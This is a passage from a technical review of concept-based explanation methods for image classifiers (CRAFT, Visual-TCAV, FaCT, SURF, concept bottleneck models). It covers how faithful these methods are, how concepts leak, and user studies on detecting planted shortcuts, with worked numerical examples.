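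An analyst can train several SAEs from independent random starts and give more weight to the concepts that recur across them. A concept that appears in only one SAE may still be real, but it is a weak basis for a claim about the network.

### Showing where a concept lies

A discovered concept comes with example crops, but these don't show where it appears in a new photograph. CRAFT makes a heatmap for each concept by tracing the amount of that concept in the photograph back to the pixels. This amount is the solution to a fitting problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT therefore uses *implicit differentiation*, which calculates how the best-fitting amounts would change if the activations changed slightly.

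In the worked example, the amount of the first concept changes at rates of 0.41, 0.18 and −0.06 per unit change in each of the three activations. Ordinary backpropagation can carry these rates back to the pixels, so CRAFT can apply Grad-CAM or another gradient method to the concept's amount instead of a logit. The resulting map shows where the network detects the concept, but not whether the concept raises the class's logit. For example, the second concept could have a bright map even though it lowers the logit by 3.

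*Concept relevance propagation*, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace one channel of a layer at a time. It needs no new dictionary because it treats the channels as concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that channels can be polysemantic. The map for one channel could then mark a wheel in one photograph and a face in another.

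De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, locate concepts that the user has chosen. They compute the CAV by subtraction instead of training a classifier, then average it over all positions. This leaves one weight pₖ for each channel k, and the concept map is

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ pₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Visual-TCAV maps a concept using the Grad-CAM formula with the concept's weights in place of the class's, so the map is the same whichever class the user asks about. To measure the concept's contribution to a class, it applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations. It then adds up the positive scores, giving more weight to channels that match the concept and positions where the map is bright. When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The method cannot currently show that a concept counts against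 one of several classes.

ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, multiplies a similar concept map by an LRP relevance map, so a place is bright only if the concept is present there and the pixels are relevant to the class. It then covers each concept's region and weights the concept by the relative drop in the class's probability. For example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of the concept maps. So far, ConEx can draw these maps only for convolutional networks.

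### Faults that concept heatmaps inherit

Attaching a concept's name to a heatmap does not make the heatmap more accurate. Visual-TCAV enlarges a coarse grid, as Grad-CAM does, and its attribution step needs a reference input, which it sets to zero activations. ConEx relies on LRP, whose results depend on the choice of rules. It also blacks out regions of the image, which may affect the network in ways unrelated to the missing concept. CRAFT's maps have the faults of whichever method traces the concept amounts back to the pixels. With Guided Backpropagation, for instance, the map for every concept would probably resemble the original photograph.

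A quick way to check for this last fault is to compare the maps of two unrelated concepts in the same photograph. If "engine" and "vegetation" have nearly the same map, the maps probably reflect the image more than the concepts.

Concept maps also cannot show when a network relies on the absence of something. De Santis and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every zebra had a "Z" tag, every taxi a "T" and every cucumber a "C". The network learned to predict "zebra" whenever neither a "T" nor a "C" was present. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag a contribution close to zero, but a concept map could not have highlighted the absence of the other two tags.

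### Building the explanation into the network

FaCT tries to avoid these approximations by changing the network. It uses *B-cos* layers, which have no added constants and multiply each weighted sum by a measure of how well the input matches the weights. In a simple version with weights w of length 1, one neuron computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity between the weights and the input. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. The same output comes from an ordinary weighted sum with the weights (0.36, 0.48). These weights depend on the input, but for any given input, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum of the pixels.

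FaCT inserts an SAE without added constants into one layer and passes only the rebuilt activations to the later layers. The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the logit, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. A heatmap needs no reference input, enlarged grid or separate importance method. On ImageNet, adding the SAE lowered the B-cos network's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

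Contributions that sum exactly to the output still do not predict how the output will change when an input changes. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the output is 5, of which the first input contributes 1.8. Setting that input to zero lowers the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44, because the weights change with the input. FaCT's contributions correctly account for one calculation, but a user who wants to know the effect of removing a concept should still remove it and run the network again.

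FaCT's shared dictionary helps explain why a network confuses two classes. When the network misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for the ball, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while two other concepts each supported only one sport. A plain B-cos heatmap of the same image did not explain the mistake. However, FaCT can explain only FaCT networks. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would have to replace it, and the explanations would describe the new network, not the original.

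### How many concepts, and from which layer

Researchers often choose the number of concepts arbitrarily. Grobrügge and colleagues note that ACE and CRAFT used 25 and another method used 10. HU-MCD instead uses the average number of segments per image, which adjusts to the class. But segments reflect how people divide up a scene, and the network may divide it differently.

Extracting too few concepts groups unrelated properties together, so the examples of a concept look mixed, while extracting too many produces near-duplicates. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may distinguish them, or the clustering may have split one concept into three. An analyst can merge the three and see whether the explanation gets worse.

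The layer searched determines what kinds of concepts can be found. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late layer of Inception v3 as a compromise between grouping textures, which earlier layers do better, and grouping objects. Searching only the last layer could miss a suspected shortcut such as a colour cast or a scanner's texture. If a concept from a late layer looks incoherent, CRAFT's recursion is a reasonable next step.

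Some concepts contribute to every decision. In one middle layer of a FaCT network, deleting a few such concepts sharply reduced accuracy, yet they do little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

### Putting names to concepts

A method that discovers a concept returns a direction and some examples, and a person usually names it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference could matter because a network that responds to faces would behave differently when people turn their backs to the camera.

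Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people which concepts they recognised. Recognition rates were 67% for HU-MCD, 50% for MCD and 46% for ACE. The rates fell to 61%, 38% and 38% when only concepts with a distinct description counted. MCD's rate fell the most because people gave several of its concepts the same description. In the earlier study of ACE, people picked out a segment from a different concept 99% of the time, but that task did not require them to name the concept the other segments shared.

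People cannot inspect every concept when there are thousands, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues automatically measure how similar the highlighted parts of different images are in DINOv2's features, and subtract the score of a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of a B-cos network. The measure needs no labelled parts, so it can cover concepts that the usual annotations leave out, such as a ship's mast. It can also penalise a concept whose highlighted parts are similar in the explained network's features but not in DINOv2's.

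Software such as CLIP-Dissect can also suggest names. It compares how strongly a concept responds to a set of images with how well CLIP matches each word to the same images, and picks the closest words. For the FaCT concepts in the basketball photograph, it suggested "balls" and "jerseys", which seem right. But it also suggested "rugby" for the people in shirts and "flexible" for the limbs, even after the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each concept.

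ConEx works in the opposite order, naming concepts before it looks for them. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of a class, and a segmentation model then searches for them in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and checks that the concepts cover enough of the object. On ImageNet, this yields 3,602 named concepts. ConEx saves the analyst from writing a list, but it could easily miss the shortcuts that make discovery worthwhile. A language model is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag as an attribute of pneumonia, and the filters favour common properties of the object over rare ones in the background. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the models that supply the attributes could enter the explanations.

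A concept's name is a hypothesis, whoever supplies it, and can be tested on new pictures. For the "barber" concept, an analyst could collect photographs of barbers away from work and of other people holding scissors. If the concept responds to the scissors and not to the barbers, it needs a different name. It also helps to check examples with a weak response, because the strongest ones tend to look alike and can make a broad concept seem narrow.

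## Checking that the concepts account for the decision

Suppose that a discovery method finds a "caption" concept in a network trained on taxi photos, and that everyone who sees the example crops recognises it. The network may still ignore captions when it predicts "cab". Let the last layer before the logits have two activations, and let the cab logit be three times the first plus four times the second. If the "caption" direction is (0.8, −0.6), each unit of "caption" adds

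3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0

to the cab logit. The layer represents the caption, perhaps because another class needs it, but the caption has no effect on this logit.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found that many visually convincing concept explanations account poorly for the network's output. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they rebuild the activations, but Kumar and Ahuja object that the size of the rebuilding error doesn't determine how far off the output will be. For example, an SAE that turns the activation (10, 1) into (10, 0) keeps 99% of the squared length, but a logit equal to five times the second number falls from 5 to 0.

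### Deleting a concept

A common check is to remove a concept and see how the output changes. To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues set a concept's amount to zero, rebuilt the activations and measured the change in the class logit. Other methods were tested by altering the image instead, with the concept's segments painted grey for ACE and filled with invented background for MCD.

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections, which also apply to deleting pixels. First, it is unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others. Nicolson and colleagues found that a "red" direction can point partly away from "blue", so subtracting red may add some blue. Second, the altered activations may be unlike those of any real image. If the amount of "brightness" is between 5 and 9 in every photograph, an amount of 0 does not represent a dark photograph, and the network's response to it may be meaningless.

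The second objection is weaker in the last layer before the logits, because a weighted sum cannot behave erratically. A more serious weakness there is that deletion tests mainly check the order of the concepts. If three concepts contribute 8, 2 and 1 to a logit, an explanation that gives them importances of 3, 2.9 and 2.8 would do as well as possible on a deletion test, because it has the order right. But a reader would think that the concepts mattered almost equally.

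### Rebuilding the logits from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative is *SURF* ("surrogate faithfulness"), which uses a surrogate to try to reproduce the network's outputs from the explanation alone. The surrogate represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the concepts to the prediction, so Kumar and Ahuja want it to be simple. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, and SURF to count errors on all classes rather than just the predicted one.

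SURF's surrogate is a weighted sum:

surrogate logit = Σₖ importanceₖ × amountₖ

The last layer of a network already has this form. Take the cab logit again, with weights (3, 4). The weights have a length of 5 and point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a perfectly faithful explanation would have one concept with this direction and an importance of 5. For an image with the activation (1, 2), the amount of the concept is

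0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

and the surrogate logit is 5 × 2.2 = 11. This equals the true logit, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2. If the explanation wrongly gave the concept an importance of 1, the surrogate logit would be 2.2, and SURF would record an error of 8.8.

The measure introduced with ICE, an earlier method that CRAFT builds on, would miss this mistake. It rebuilds the activation from the concept amounts, then applies the network's own last layer. Here the rebuilt activation is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which gives a logit of 11 whatever importance the explanation states. The measure for another method, ConceptSHAP, also ignores the importances. It trains an extra network to rebuild the activations, which in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment meant learning roughly a million numbers, too many for a reader to do the calculation mentally.

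SURF reports two errors. The *logit error* is the average absolute difference between the true and surrogate logits over all classes and images. The *probability error* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over images. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability error is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The probability error is easier to compare between networks because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the size of logits varies. But it can be small even when the surrogate's logits for unlikely classes are wrong, and the logit error counts those mistakes in full.

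### A check with random concepts

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three kinds of explanation that they could already rank by quality. The first kind was perfect and used the weights of the last layer, as in the example above. The second kept those directions but had random importances, and the third had random directions too. A sound measure should give no error for the first kind and more error as the randomness increases. The table shows the probability error under each measure, averaged over ten runs.

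| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not distinguish the perfect explanation from one with random importances, and ConceptSHAP's measure gave the completely random explanation the best score. Only SURF ranked all three explanations correctly.

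The first row is an easy test for SURF because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate. The second row is more informative because any measure meant to evaluate a whole explanation should detect random importances. SURF's probability error differs only slightly between the two random explanations, though its logit error rises more clearly, from 2.70 to 3.17.

### Seven methods compared

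Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained to sort the Caltech-101 photographs by object. Each method found five concepts per class. The last column shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the network's.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
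| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's surrogate usually picked the right class, but its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. This can happen if the surrogate's logits are in roughly the right order but much too small. Suppose one class has a logit of 11 and a hundred others have a logit of 1. The top class then has a probability of 0.995. If the surrogate shrinks every logit to a fifth of its size, the same class still comes first, but its probability drops to 0.07.

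Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful in the settings they tested, for two main reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts predict the class's logit poorly for other images. Second, MCD and HU-MCD need a leftover part to account for the whole logit, and an explanation cannot show that part to a user meaningfully.

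The benchmark is a harsh test for methods that were not designed to reproduce every logit. An engineer who asks why a photo was labeled "cab" may not need the explanation to predict the zebra logit too, but someone who asks why it was labeled "cab" rather than "zebra" should. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which have no sign and were not meant to be used as weights in a sum, so some of its error may come from the surrogate rather than the concepts.

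The ranking also depends on the task. When a network predicted attributes of faces, MCD's surrogate matched 96.6% of its predictions and the SAE's matched 81.9%. When a vision transformer estimated people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.14 years.

SURF can also help choose the number of concepts. MCD and HU-MCD became steadily more faithful as the number grew and then levelled off, which suggests stopping at that point. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. The general advantage reported when HU-MCD was introduced had been measured with a deletion test.

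### Limits of the linear surrogate

SURF applies only to the last layer before the logits, where the remaining step is linear. Explanations of earlier layers need a different check.

A linear surrogate can penalise even a correct explanation. Suppose that either a harbour or open sea is enough for the output "ship", and that having both adds nothing. No weighted sum can reproduce this rule. A more flexible surrogate would fit better, but it could also compute parts of the decision that the explanation leaves out, as ConceptSHAP's does. SURF's result is best read as how much of the output a person could recover with simple arithmetic.

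A low error doesn't make an explanation useful. The perfect explanation in the random-concept check has a single concept per class, which amounts to explaining "cab" by "resembles a cab". Kumar and Ahuja therefore advise researchers to also assess how well people understand the concepts.

### Making the network decide through concepts

Another approach is to build a network whose output depends on named concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) first predicts the concepts in an image and then computes the logits from those predictions. Suppose that a CBM has two concepts and two classes:

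cab logit = 1 × wheels + 4 × roof sign

private car logit = 3 × wheels − 1 × roof sign

If a photo scores 1 for "wheels" and 0.1 for "roof sign", the logits are 1.4 for "cab" and 2.9 for "private car", so the network predicts "private car". Someone who can see a roof sign in the photo can correct that score to 1. The logits become 5 and 2, and the prediction changes to "cab". Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*.

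The second step needs no surrogate, because its weights are part of the network. But the explanation is right only if the first step scores the concepts correctly. If the "roof sign" score responds to yellow paint, the explanation will be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

The original version of this design requires someone to label the concepts in the training images, and forcing every decision through a fixed list can lower accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand labelling by using a language model to list the concepts and an object detector to find them. Its network, which builds on CLIP, scores both the image and each class name on the same list of concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the five largest products. It classified 81.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary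 classifier using the same CLIP features. For bird species, the figures were 75.0% and 84.5%.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Shi and colleagues describe a photo that their network labelled "barbershop" mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. Setting the class's score for that concept to zero corrected the prediction. Edits like this can have side effects, because the same score applies to every image. In another case, the network favoured "barbershop" over "barber chair" because it linked "a customer" more strongly with "barbershop". Making the two links equal corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and introduced two errors.

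To test corrections more systematically, Shi and colleagues moderately raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that they raised the scores of the wrong concepts. Accuracy was then 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds, so the benefit depended on which concepts they raised.

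This is good evidence that the scores are related to their names, but the size of the gain may be misleading. The object detector that labelled the training images searched each one only for concepts listed for its true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, the corrections partly revealed the true class.

Raising the scores by four times as much left accuracy below its starting point on both datasets. Replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels cut ImageNet accuracy to 49.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to missing labels and the loss of information about how strongly each concept was present.

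Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, also replaced up to 110 predicted bird concepts per image with their true values. Their own model made fewer errors as they corrected more concepts, but two other bottleneck models, PCBM and CSS, made more. If a network bases its decisions on the named concepts, correcting those concepts should not make it less accurate.

### Information that leaks through the scores

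One reason corrections can hurt is *leakage*, which occurs when concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they name. Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, so the true value of "black wings" is 1 for each. A network might still learn to give crows a score of 0.9 and ravens 0.7. The output layer can then separate the two species with a threshold of 0.8, and the explanation will attribute the distinction to "black wings" even though both species have them. If a person corrects both scores to 1, the network can no longer distinguish the two species.

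In this example, a concept score reveals more about the class than the true concept does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this *task leakage* and distinguishes it from *inter-concept leakage*, where the score for one concept also contains information about another. Either kind can occur even when concept accuracy is high. The "black wings" scores here are correct for every crow and raven at a threshold of 0.5.

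Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes *hard* bottlenecks that do this. Even a hard bottleneck can leak if the network learns to give a wrong answer for one class, for example by reporting a yellow beak for every raven. It may also lose accuracy if the list of concepts is too short to separate the classes. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. This can improve accuracy, but it tends to increase leakage.

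*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage of four designs. It uses one measure for each of the two kinds of leakage, and both measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. A score of zero means that the predictions contain no extra information, either about the class or about one another. The ProbCBM design represents uncertainty about each concept.

| Design | Leakage about the class | Leakage between concepts |
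|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. A low leakage score can also be misleading. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain its decision.

### Random concepts in a bottleneck

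A *post-hoc* bottleneck saves effort by keeping a trained network fixed and learning only two small steps, one from activations to concept scores and another from the scores to the classes. Even if its accuracy is close to the original network's, the concepts may not capture what the network uses.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) tested whether the concepts account for the decision by replacing the learned concept directions with random ones and training only the output layer. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of the original network. On bird photographs and other standard image datasets, bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random directions.

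The earlier cab example shows how this works. The activation is (1, 2) and the true logit is 11. Take two meaningless "concepts", one that adds the two activations and one that subtracts the second from the first. Their scores are 3 and −1. An output layer with weights of 3.5 and −0.5 then gives

3.5 × 3 − 0.5 × (−1) = 11

and these weights give the correct logit for every other activation too. The two scores contain everything that the two activations did, so the output layer can undo the scrambling. If someone named the scores "wheels" and "roof sign", the explanation would look reasonable and the accuracy would be perfect.

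Real layers have far more activations, but the output layer may not need one random direction for each. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations all lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, *m* random directions are enough to recover them exactly, under some assumptions about the network. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes making it harder for random directions to suffice by splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. According to its analysis, the total number of random concepts needed to keep the classes separable then grows in proportion to the number of branching points.

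A simpler safeguard is to let each decision use only a few concepts. Shi and colleagues compared five bottlenecks under a limit of five effective concepts. On ImageNet, their own model reached 70.5% accuracy, while an older one, LM4CV, reached 3.8%. A model whose accuracy drops this far under the limit was probably combining small amounts of information from many scores, which is hard for a reader to follow even when each score is named after a concept.

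### Accurate classes from inaccurate concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes, to see how wrong the concepts could be without lowering accuracy. They trained concept predictors in several ways and tested each with two output layers. One layer learned its weights from the data, and the other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, such as "red, striped and square". Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

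| How the concept predictor learned | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned weights | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

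None of the failures was visible with the learned weights. The Grounding DINO row also shows that average concept accuracy can make a model look better than it is. Any one shape lacks most of the colours and textures, so a predictor that often misses the ones present will still be right most of the time.

Random labelling mistakes did little damage because they averaged out during training, but systematic mistakes did not average out. For example, if the labelling software reports "boat" whenever it detects water, the "boat" direction will partly represent water. The artificial shapes are unlike the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on, so these models may do better on ordinary pictures.

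Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a check for people who borrow concept pictures from another dataset. Train a simple classifier to tell the activations of the borrowed pictures from those of the task's own images, and compute

2 × (1 − 2 × error rate)

The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess, with an error rate of 0.5, and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time. A value that high suggests that the concepts may not carry over. On Elements, the result correlated above 0.9 with how much worse the concept predictors did on new kinds of pictures. The check needs no concept labels for the task's images, so it is practical for an X-ray classifier whose concept pictures come from a different hospital.

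None of this rules out leakage. The predictor in the first row of the table had perfect concept accuracy, but its learned output layer scored 0.56 on a published leakage measure where 0 means no leakage.

### Removing concepts from a bottleneck

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the concepts that contributed most determined their model's decisions. For each image, they kept only the top few concepts, or removed them, and compared the results with those from doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen concepts. They drew the random concepts only from those that supported the prediction, which made the comparison demanding. With all concepts kept, accuracy was 81.7% on ImageNet and 76.5% on birds.

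| Concepts affected | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top three | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Keep three at random | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Remove the top three | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Remove three at random | 47.8% | 27.2% |

The explanation therefore identifies scores the model depends on. Keeping the top five preserved nearly all the accuracy on both datasets, but this is unsurprising because the model adds up only five contributions.

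These tests cannot show that a score means what its name suggests. A bottleneck with random concepts could also pass them, since removing its largest contributions would change the output. The shuffled-label control is better evidence about meaning because it tests what happens when people act on the names.

### Concepts that respond to the wrong place

A score can also be right for the wrong reason. If most horned animals in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can predict "horn" from the grass and usually be correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that the concepts in concept bottlenecks often do not correspond to the relevant part of the image.

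The SL-CBM model makes a map for each concept as part of its calculation. It computes a weighted sum for each concept at every position in the last grid of activations. To score a concept, it combines that concept's map with an overall comparison of the image and the concept. The map for a class is the sum of the concept maps, weighted by their importance for that class. During training, a penalty encourages each position to respond to only a few concepts.

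Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in which people have outlined attributes such as horns and tails. They measured how much of each map's highlighted area fell within the outline, and adjusted the result for classification accuracy. SL-CBM scored 44.6%, CSS 39.3%, and two versions of PCBM 21.6% and 13.9%. CSS scored slightly higher than SL-CBM, 17.1% against 16.2%, on the standard overlap measure, which also penalises a map for missing part of the outline.

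The comparison is not entirely fair, because PCBM and CSS do not make their own maps and Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for them. A poor map could result from Grad-CAM rather than the model, especially on a vision transformer. SL-CBM's better response to corrected concepts is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on the method used to make the maps. A map that a model makes itself can still cover the wrong place. In one photograph, SL-CBM's map showed that the model had failed to find the tail.

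In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered images to test the link between a concept and its location. They studied three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They took one set of concept scores from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and another from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how much each score changed.

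If a score depends on the right evidence, covering more of that evidence should change the score more. Mollapour and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between the amount of evidence covered and the change in the score. The table gives the range of this correlation across four datasets.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
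| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither model was better on every concept, so a single faithfulness score for a whole model would hide large differences between its concepts. The high figures for vessels need some caution because vessels spread across most of the retina. Covering almost any region covers some of them, so the correlation may partly reflect how much of the picture was black.

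Mollapour and colleagues also added irrelevant marks to the photographs. When the picture included a hospital logo, MedSAM's new explanations for vessels overlapped with the original ones by only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means no change. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations for lesions barely changed on two of the datasets.

The study used only 40 photographs, ten from each dataset, and most of MedSAM's correlations were not statistically significant. It also tested only the concept scores, not a diagnosis. A hospital that wanted to know whether lesions determined a diagnosis would have to change the lesion score, or the lesions in the photograph, and see whether the diagnosis changed.

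## Testing whether explanations help people judge a model

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people by asking participants to identify what a network relies on, decide whether it is fit for use, or predict its output for new images. Few of the studies below gave saliency maps and concept scores to comparable groups, so most of the comparison is between separate experiments, which also differ in their networks, tasks and participants.

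### The photo or the caption

In the 2017 paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For the first network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in some or all of the pictures.

The researchers tested each network on photos without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied more on the photo than on the caption. By this standard, all four networks relied mainly on the photo for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores matched these results. The score for the photo was high for cabs in all four networks, and for cucumbers it was higher in networks that were more accurate on uncaptioned photos.

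The standard is only approximate, because a network that could use either the picture or the caption would do well without captions, even if it followed the caption whenever there was one. Testing the network on pictures of cabs with the caption "zebra" would have shown which one it relied on when they conflicted.

Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps to 50 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The maps came from the two networks at the extremes, one trained with correct captions and the other with random ones. Each worker judged only one network, in six tasks that paired each of the three classes with each of two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the photo and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

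The workers identified the more important clue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If this percentage covers all 300 judgements, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the maps may have helped slightly or not at all. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between the clues or chose the wrong one. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

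The results for cabs show how misleading the maps could be. For the network trained with correct captions, the workers rated the caption as more important than the photo. For the network trained with random captions, they saw no clear difference between the two, although a random word could not have helped the network recognise a cab. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other did not, so their conclusions depended on which kind they were shown.

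The paper reports no condition in which workers saw TCAV scores. It compares what people concluded from saliency maps with computed scores. However, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that users in this study were "almost always" right when they had TCAV scores. Been Kim is an author of both works, so the statement may refer to unpublished data. But Yeh and colleagues give no number or design for this condition, and they describe the networks differently. They write that one network depended on the caption and the other on the object, whereas the original paper reports that both relied more on the photo for cabs. Without further details, their statement is not good evidence that people did better with TCAV.

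Even a well-documented result of this kind would show little, because someone who reads "photo 0.9, caption 0.3" only has to pick the larger number. In practice, the difficult step is suspecting the caption in the first place, and the workers didn't have to do that because the question already mentioned it.

### Networks with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know about the tag and has to decide whether the network is sound. Their experiment includes this decision.

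The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the backgrounds of those images. In the bone-age task, for example, only X-rays from the "pre-puberty" group had the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then verified that each network had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the linked class. If 180 of 200 pictures switch, the network's score is 0.9. They treated a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is a firmer standard than the caption experiment's because it directly shows that the signal changes the output.

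With a faulty and a sound network for the same task, they could compare saliency maps in three ways, using the structural similarity index (SSIM):

- For a *known* shortcut, they compared the faulty network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High similarity is good.
- For an *unknown* shortcut, they compared the two networks' maps of ordinary pictures without the signal. High similarity is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
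- For *false alarms*, they compared the two networks' maps of pictures that contain the signal. High similarity is bad here too, because the sound network then looks faulty.

The table gives the results for X-rays of the hand. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high similarity.

| Signal and method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm |
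|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Tag, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Tag, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Blur, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Blur, Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

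All four methods marked the tag when the picture contained one, but none reliably marked the blurred background. Guided Backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag, but it also gave the most false alarms. Both results fit the earlier finding that it largely redraws the photograph, which would include the tag whether or not the network uses it.

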